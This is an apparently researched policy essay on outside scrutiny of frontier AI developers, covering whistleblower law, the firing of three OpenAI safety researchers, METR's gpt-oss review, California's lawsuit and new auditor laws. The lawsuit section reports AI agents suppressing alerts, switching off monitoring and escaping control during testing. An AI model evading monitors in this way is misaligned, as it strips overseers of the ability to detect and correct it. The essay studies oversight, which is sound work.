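None of these measures clearly protects an employee who talks to METR. Suppose an engineer's team switched off a monitor for a week, as in the example of Apollo's interviews, but this time in breach of the company's published safety framework. A large developer that breaks its framework also breaks SB 53, so if the engineer's job is to manage safety risks, that law protects her when she tells the attorney general. It doesn't protect her when she tells a non-profit evaluator, and the federal bill would leave the same gap. Under the EU directive, a private talk with an evaluator is neither a report to an authority nor clearly a disclosure to the public.

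Legislators have some reason to protect employees who go to officials but not those who go to outside evaluators. Officials have a legal duty to keep secrets, while an evaluator may soon work with the company's competitors. But an attorney general's office is unlikely to have staff who can tell a dangerous gap in monitoring from a harmless one, so it might need an evaluator to explain an employee's report. METR and similar groups may also notice a problem before an employee is certain enough to go to the authorities.

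Embedded evaluation makes the gap more important, since it depends on staff speaking frankly. An employee who talks to an embedded evaluator is protected only by the company's permission, which the company can interpret or withdraw. A legislature could fix this by protecting anyone who speaks to an evaluator the company has engaged, about matters within the scope of the evaluation. That would not protect people who contact the Midas Project, but a company that had invited an evaluator in would find it hard to object.

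### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang shows how much depends on these unwritten permissions. On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, describes what followed. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff saw that some of the three had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

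Greenblatt already had permission to see some of OpenAI's records for the Hugging Face investigation, in which Korbak was the company's contact. Balesni said the security staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information, and the three researchers deny being its source.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply | OpenAI's public position |
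|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and his use of unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluation group |
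| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked for the access to end nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes | OpenAI had no problem with the access itself |

OpenAI gave its fullest public explanation on 9 October, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It also said that it forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It gave no further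 details, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation for their firing. In a post reproduced in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni wrote on X that the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests, Associated Press (2026) reported. He later sounded less sure, saying in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that part of him wished it had been only a badly run investigation by paranoid and exhausted people.

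Outsiders can't settle the dispute from this evidence. OpenAI may have found something serious that it can't describe without revealing a secret or harming its position in a future lawsuit. But it could have told the three researchers privately, in writing, what it believed they had done, and they say it didn't. Their support for slowing AI development doesn't explain the dismissals by itself, because 394 OpenAI employees signed the same petition. Their close contact with outside safety groups was more unusual, and both sides agree that it played a part. The researchers' messages were set to disappear, so neither side can use the deleted chats to show whether they leaked anything.

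In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni made requests that would help their former colleagues more than themselves. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise of employee-like access for outside evaluators, avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, protect open discussion with outside safety groups, and set out clearly how staff may work with those groups. A research leader told staff that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations.

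OpenAI gave up nothing in that agreement, and thezvi suggested that clear rules for staff would be an early test of it. The agreements OpenAI announced in November added some clarity, because the company now keeps a list of employees whom evaluators may speak to freely. But the list doesn't protect anyone on it who says something unwelcome. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outsiders, and Wang feared that staff would not tell auditors "what's really going on". Both have an obvious grievance, but the fear they describe is easy to believe.

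SB 53 might give the researchers some help, since all three worked on safety and may well count as covered employees. Balesni says he discussed his concerns with a board member and a senior executive. If a court accepted that he had reported a specific and substantial danger to someone with authority, and that this contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove it would have fired him anyway. His messages to Greenblatt would not be protected, and OpenAI could cite them as its legitimate reason for firing him. An employee who warns both her managers and an evaluator can therefore give the company a lawful explanation for firing her.

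On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. Constantin reported that they also asked whether it had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and wanted Sam Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, but a letter from members of Congress can't force a company to answer. By the end of November, news outlets had reported no reply from OpenAI, no lawsuit by the researchers and no official finding about the dismissals.

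### Lawyers, insurance and secure channels

An employee who has found something worrying should speak to her own lawyer before she speaks to an evaluator or a journalist. US trade-secret law lets her show confidential material to a lawyer or a government official, in confidence, if she does so solely to report or investigate suspected lawbreaking. This exception doesn't cover showing it to METR or a newspaper. The Government Accountability Project and Whistleblower Aid give whistleblowers legal help, so she doesn't have to pay a private firm to learn which reports the law protects.

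If an employee first reports a danger to a manager or authority named in the law, and keeps a dated note of the report, she has evidence of a protected report before the company has any reason to accuse her of a leak. Copying internal documents as proof without legal advice is risky, because it could give the company a separate reason to dismiss her.

An employee who talks to outside researchers also needs a safe way to communicate. Company laptops and messaging services are poor choices because the employer can read them, and OpenAI's investigation shows that an employer may also ask to see a personal phone. Disappearing encrypted messages protect the employee if someone takes her phone, but they also destroy the evidence that she kept the company's secrets, and deleting messages once a lawsuit looks likely can get her into trouble. When a company has approved contact with an evaluator,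 the employee and the evaluator are safer if they agree on a channel in writing and keep the messages. Since November 2025, the European AI Office has run an encrypted tool that lets people report breaches of the EU's rules anonymously.

Outside researchers who face legal threats over good-faith security research can apply to the Security Research Legal Defense Fund, a non-profit set up in 2023 to help pay for lawyers. Finding a way to steal other users' chats would fit the fund's purpose well, but getting a chatbot to produce racist abuse might not, because it may not count as security research. Many companies' safe harbours exclude that kind of work for the same reason.

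Small watchdogs need money for lawyers even if nobody sues them. Suppose a subpoena demands three years of emails, and a lawyer charging $500 an hour needs 150 hours to review them and argue about what the group must hand over. The bill would be $75,000. Insurance can cover such costs, but the Midas Project's experience suggests that a group should buy it before getting into a dispute with a large company. Funders could pay the premiums as part of an ordinary grant, or jointly promise to cover the legal costs of groups that insurers refuse.

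## What makes a company act on outside findings?

Most outsiders can't order a company to do anything. They can embarrass it in public, advise it in private, take their evidence to an attorney general or a court, or ask legislators for a law. Companies have sometimes changed course after such pressure, but showing that the pressure was the cause is much harder, because a company that fixes a fault after criticism may have planned to fix it anyway.

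### Naming companies in public

The best evidence about publicity comes from facial analysis software, an older technology. In early 2018, an audit called Gender Shades tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It used the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits of members of parliament, and found that the software made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women. The auditors named the companies when they published the results: IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++.

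In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) reported August 2018 results for the same portraits. All three companies had released new versions of their software within seven months of the first audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error rates by 5.72 to 8.3 points.

The researchers also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's software misclassified 31.37% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%, although their overall error rates were only 8.66% and 6.60%. The companies named in Gender Shades now had much lower error rates than these two.

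The follow-up to Gender Shades is one of the few studies of outside scrutiny with both a repeated test and a comparison group. But the named companies weren't chosen at random, and Gender Shades had no earlier scores for Amazon and Kairos, so those two may have been improving too. The named companies also knew which portraits the auditors used, so they could have raised their scores on that kind of picture without doing as well on others. Errors fell most for darker-skinned women, as expected if the companies were responding to the criticism, though that group also had the most room for improvement.

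Frontier developers have also given in to publicity. OpenAI backed down over Daniel Kokotajlo's shares after press coverage, and according to Founders Pledge, Google made Gemini less manipulative after FAR.AI's tests. In both cases the company could end the embarrassment without giving up much.

Publicity has done less to make companies more open in general. Average scores on the Stanford-led transparency index fell in 2025, although the index had also changed. Improving its face-analysis software gives a company a better product to sell, but publishing details of its training data may help competitors or invite a lawsuit.

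### Advice in private

METR's review of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, shows what one company did with advice it had asked for. OpenAI planned to test how dangerous someone could make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, by retraining it for harm itself and measuring the result. METR (2025) read an early draft of the research paper, a description of the training data and transcripts of tests on another model, then met OpenAI's researchers and made 17 recommendations.

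| Type of recommendation | Number made | Number OpenAI implemented | Urgent ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | None made |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 5 of 6 |

METR counted the remaining urgent recommendation as partly addressed. OpenAI turned down the other eight of the 17 and told METR why. METR notes that OpenAI claims in its model card to have adopted nine, perhaps because it counted the partly addressed one.

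Some of the changes affected important evidence. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures, so a model's danger rating might depend on it. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of the test had overstated how well models did, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on procedures with deliberate errors, which made its attempt to produce a dangerous model more realistic.

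OpenAI was less willing to reveal how it would judge the results. METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model "High", the level at which OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards. The company first described a "holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but it didn't share them. METR could therefore improve the measurements but could not check whether OpenAI judged them by a consistent standard.

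OpenAI had also limited what METR could recommend. Proposals had to concern the tests or the model's abilities, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and take no more than 14 business days. An earlier version of the guidelines had also covered safeguards. OpenAI didn't ask METR whether it should release the model. OpenAI accepted eight of METR's 17 recommendations, and would probably have accepted a smaller share if METR had been free to make more demanding ones.

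The link between advice and action is clearer here than in most cases, because METR made its recommendations before OpenAI ran the final experiments. Other outside reviewers also gave advice, so METR can't claim all the credit. Readers can't compare the drafts, because OpenAI considers them confidential. OpenAI also had METR remove a reference to the differences between an early draft and the published paper, though METR said the removal did not alter its conclusions. METR's review appeared on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after OpenAI released the models with its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

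### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

An outsider has more influence when the company needs an official's consent. OpenAI's non-profit board controlled its commercial subsidiary, but in December 2024 the company said it would explore a structure in which the non-profit would own part of the business without controlling it. In April 2025 more than 50 Californian non-profits, foundations and labour groups petitioned the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate the company. They argued that the plan would hand the benefits of AI to "a handful of corporate investors and high-level employees", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025). OpenAI replied that it intended to strengthen the non-profit and was not selling it.

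OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 after discussions with non-profit groups and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, as The Independent's *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* reported. It then asked both attorneys general to approve a different plan, which would make the subsidiary a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider its mission as well as its shareholders. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared the restructuring later that year. In return, OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

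The coalition did not stop the restructuring, but OpenAI gave up the original plan and accepted conditions. No one can say how much the petition contributed, because Elon Musk was fighting the company in court at the time and the attorneys general were conducting their own review. The attorneys general also had power that the petitioners lacked, since OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and both states oversee non-profits.

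The conditions may have been too weak for the danger that followed. The committee is part of OpenAI, and it did not prevent the Hugging Face attack the next summer.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta opened an investigation into that attack in September 2026 and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Using general laws not written for AI, the complaint alleges that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition, partly by making misleading statements about safety. It also alleges that the company's unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or many people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants court orders restricting OpenAI's conduct, repayment of any profits from it, and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

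The penalty alone would hardly trouble OpenAI. The complaint says the company reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court found 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would total $400,000 at $2,500 per violation. It would be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement to every customer. A court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models, or to give up profits, could matter much more.

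Most of the evidence described in news reports came from OpenAI, including the figure of 80. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. The complaint's figure of about 700 agents in the attack matches the number METR published in August. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the attorney general's office says that OpenAI "and third parties" have since identified similar attacks. OpenAI might have disclosed less if METR and Redwood had not been examining the same events, but nobody outside the company can show that.

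Outside findings could also help the state prove what OpenAI knew. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". A dated report warning a company about a weakness makes it harder for the company to claim it did not know. SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general had made a similar accusation in June, when he sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users and said it had ignored "internal and external safety warnings".

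OpenAI uses outside scrutiny in its defence. Its spokesman pointed to the independent report on the attack as part of an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, and said the state was singling OpenAI out for something every major developer had found. Companies will have a good reason to invite investigators if courts accept that defence, but company lawyers may advise against it if the investigators' reports mostly help the other side.

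Even an attorney general can struggle to get records. The complaint says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court had ruled on any of the claims by the end of November, so the suit is not yet evidence that litigation makes a frontier developer safer.

### What the law requires now and later

It was broadly true at the end of November 2026 that no United States law required frontier developers to let outsiders evaluate their models, though an Illinois law will require audits later. A European code calls for outside evaluation. News reports sometimes leave out both when they say that no law requires it.

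| Measure | Outside checks on frontier developers | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | None required, but large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part in their assessments | In force since January 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluation of models with systemic risks, with exceptions | Voluntary, but one way to comply with the binding AI Act |
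| White House Accord | An external auditor | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | None required; they regulate the auditors | Signed in September 2026; main duties start in 2027 and later |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Annual independent audits of the largest developers | Audits begin in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size | A bill in Congress |

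SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26*, makes certain developers publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can bring the case. The law also makes large developers state how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, though a company can lawfully answer that none did. Outsiders can still use what a company publishes, as the Midas Project did in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

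California nearly made audits compulsory in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the models it covered to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026, according to a bill summary on LegiPlex. Newsom objected that the bill set strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting.

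Companies that sign the EU's code take on more obligations. For models that pose systemic risks, they agree to appoint qualified independent evaluators in addition to doing their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if a reasonable search finds nobody suitable. The developer chooses the evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that breach the Act's rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

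No court can enforce the White House Accord, which six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed with President Trump on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the federal approach that executives endorsed that week as favouring self-regulation over government oversight. The accord could still gain some legal weight indirectly. If a signatory falsely told customers that an outsider had audited it, a state could sue under the same kind of law as in California's case against OpenAI.

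The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make outside audits a national requirement. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with others in July 2026. It would also require risk-management frameworks and incident reports, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a senior OpenAI executive has endorsed the bill's plan for third-party reviews. The sponsors want uniform standards instead of differing state laws. A national law would cover developers in every state, but if it displaced state laws and proved weak, states would have less power to compensate.

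### How California will choose its verifiers

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government has approved to assess the risks of AI systems. California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, sets up the first such scheme in the United States. In the law, approving an IVO is called "designating" it, and an auditor can work without being designated.

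The state's Government Operations Agency must first publish the application rules and criteria. The law gave it until January 2028, but Newsom brought the deadline forward to 1 May 2027 in an order he signed nine days after the law. The agency must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

An applicant then submits its qualifications, its proposed tests and methods, and documents that let the agency check its claims. The agency considers whether the applicant has enough technical staff, can assess the risks of an AI system, and is free from control by the companies it assesses. The chaptered text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets an IVO take payment from the company at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

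Starting a year after its designation, an IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and relevant sources of funding. The agency can suspend or end the designation, and its procedures must take account of poor work, false statements, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses, among other things. The agency would have to consider an incident like the theft of METR's access key.

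A companion law, AB 1405, covers auditors who don't seek the title. From January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The agency has to begin registering auditors by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* sets out the main duties:

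- Auditors can't take a job where a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they can't assess their own earlier work.
- They can't assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months.
- Their reports must describe the audit's limits, any faults and how to correct them, and whether the company followed its own safety standards.
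- They must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

An auditor that breaks these rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general. Accenture could become an early test of how strictly the rules are read. Under a strict reading, it might not be allowed to audit Anthropic while selling services built on Claude, though under a lenient one, keeping the teams separate might be enough.

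SB 813 may not apply to much of the work that evaluators do now. It covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final text does not. A test of whether a model can help with virology might therefore not require registration.

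Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. SB 813 explicitly makes this voluntary and offers only a modest incentive. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

### The fear of rubber-stamping

An earlier version of SB 813 would have given companies a much stronger reason to act on outside findings. If an approved body had certified a model, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and an injured person would have had to prove otherwise. The drafting history on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators later removed this presumption. It would have encouraged companies to look for the most lenient verifier, but without it they have less to gain from any audit.

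Business groups opposed the California laws for other reasons. The state's Chamber of Commerce argued that a registry without clear standards would "promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance said California was setting up its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. Both groups represent companies that would rather avoid extra rules, but the Chamber had a point, because an auditor can pass almost any model without breaking a standard if nobody has agreed how much help with a weapon is too much.

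Fathom, which the Senate's analysts list as the source of SB 813, believes competition can benefit the public if the government punishes bad verifiers. In its statement on the FRONTIER Act, Fathom (2026) said the bill sets adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk as the one public standard and leaves the methods to competing licensed verifiers. The government could revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". Verifiers could improve their tests as the science advances, while a law that fixed the tests would soon go out of date.

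This would work well for common failures. If a verifier approves safeguards that users defeat every week, its mistakes will soon be obvious. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier might keep its licence for years. Suppose it has five clients, each with a 2% chance per year of an accident bad enough to expose the verifier's poor work. The chance of no such accident in three years is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%. Fathom accepts part of this objection and wants the bill to give the government more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

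Regulators could catch a careless verifier sooner by repeating a sample of its tests, as the independent colleges did in Gujarat. They could also stop companies from choosing their own verifiers. A four-person panel appointed under Newsom's order suggested in November that California consider assigning evaluations itself. It also recommended licensing IVOs and revoking the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR's Rif Saurous, quoted in the article, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers. METR already refuses fees, so a rule about payment alone would not remove this pressure.

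The panel's recommendations go well beyond the laws Newsom had just signed. It wants the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Companies would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days, and the state could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. Legislators could not introduce the recommendations as bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December.

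### When companies don't change

Developers have also weakened promises while outsiders were watching closely. Anthropic and others softened or dropped commitments to pause development, which were expensive to keep and which no official could enforce. Outside criticism may have made further retreats more embarrassing, but it did not restore the commitments.

Companies sometimes make partial concessions. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings within two weeks of the Reuters report on its demands for editorial control. The timing suggests the report helped, but Anthropic and METR were already negotiating, Anthropic disputed parts of the report, and METR could have refused to sign a worse contract. The report also covered OpenAI, whose later agreements were more restrictive.

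Outsiders are more likely to tell donors about the faults a company fixed than the ones it ignored. Companies, by contrast, may say they had planned a change all along if it might look like an admission of guilt. METR's table for gpt-oss is useful because it includes the recommendations that OpenAI didn't adopt. Other evaluators could publish similar lists, with dates, and check them again six months later.

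A watchdog could borrow from the Gujarat experiment to test whether public naming makes companies fix faults. Suppose it finds the same minor fault at six companies, tells all of them privately, and publicly names three chosen at random. If only the three named companies fix the fault within two months, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. The watchdog could then name the rest. It shouldn't try this with a fault that puts people in danger. There are also so few frontier developers that one unusual company could spoil the result.

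Internal records would be even better evidence. An email in which a manager orders a fix because METR's report is about to come out would show why the company acted. Outsiders rarely see such emails, but California's suit could make some of them public if it gets far enough that OpenAI has to hand over documents.
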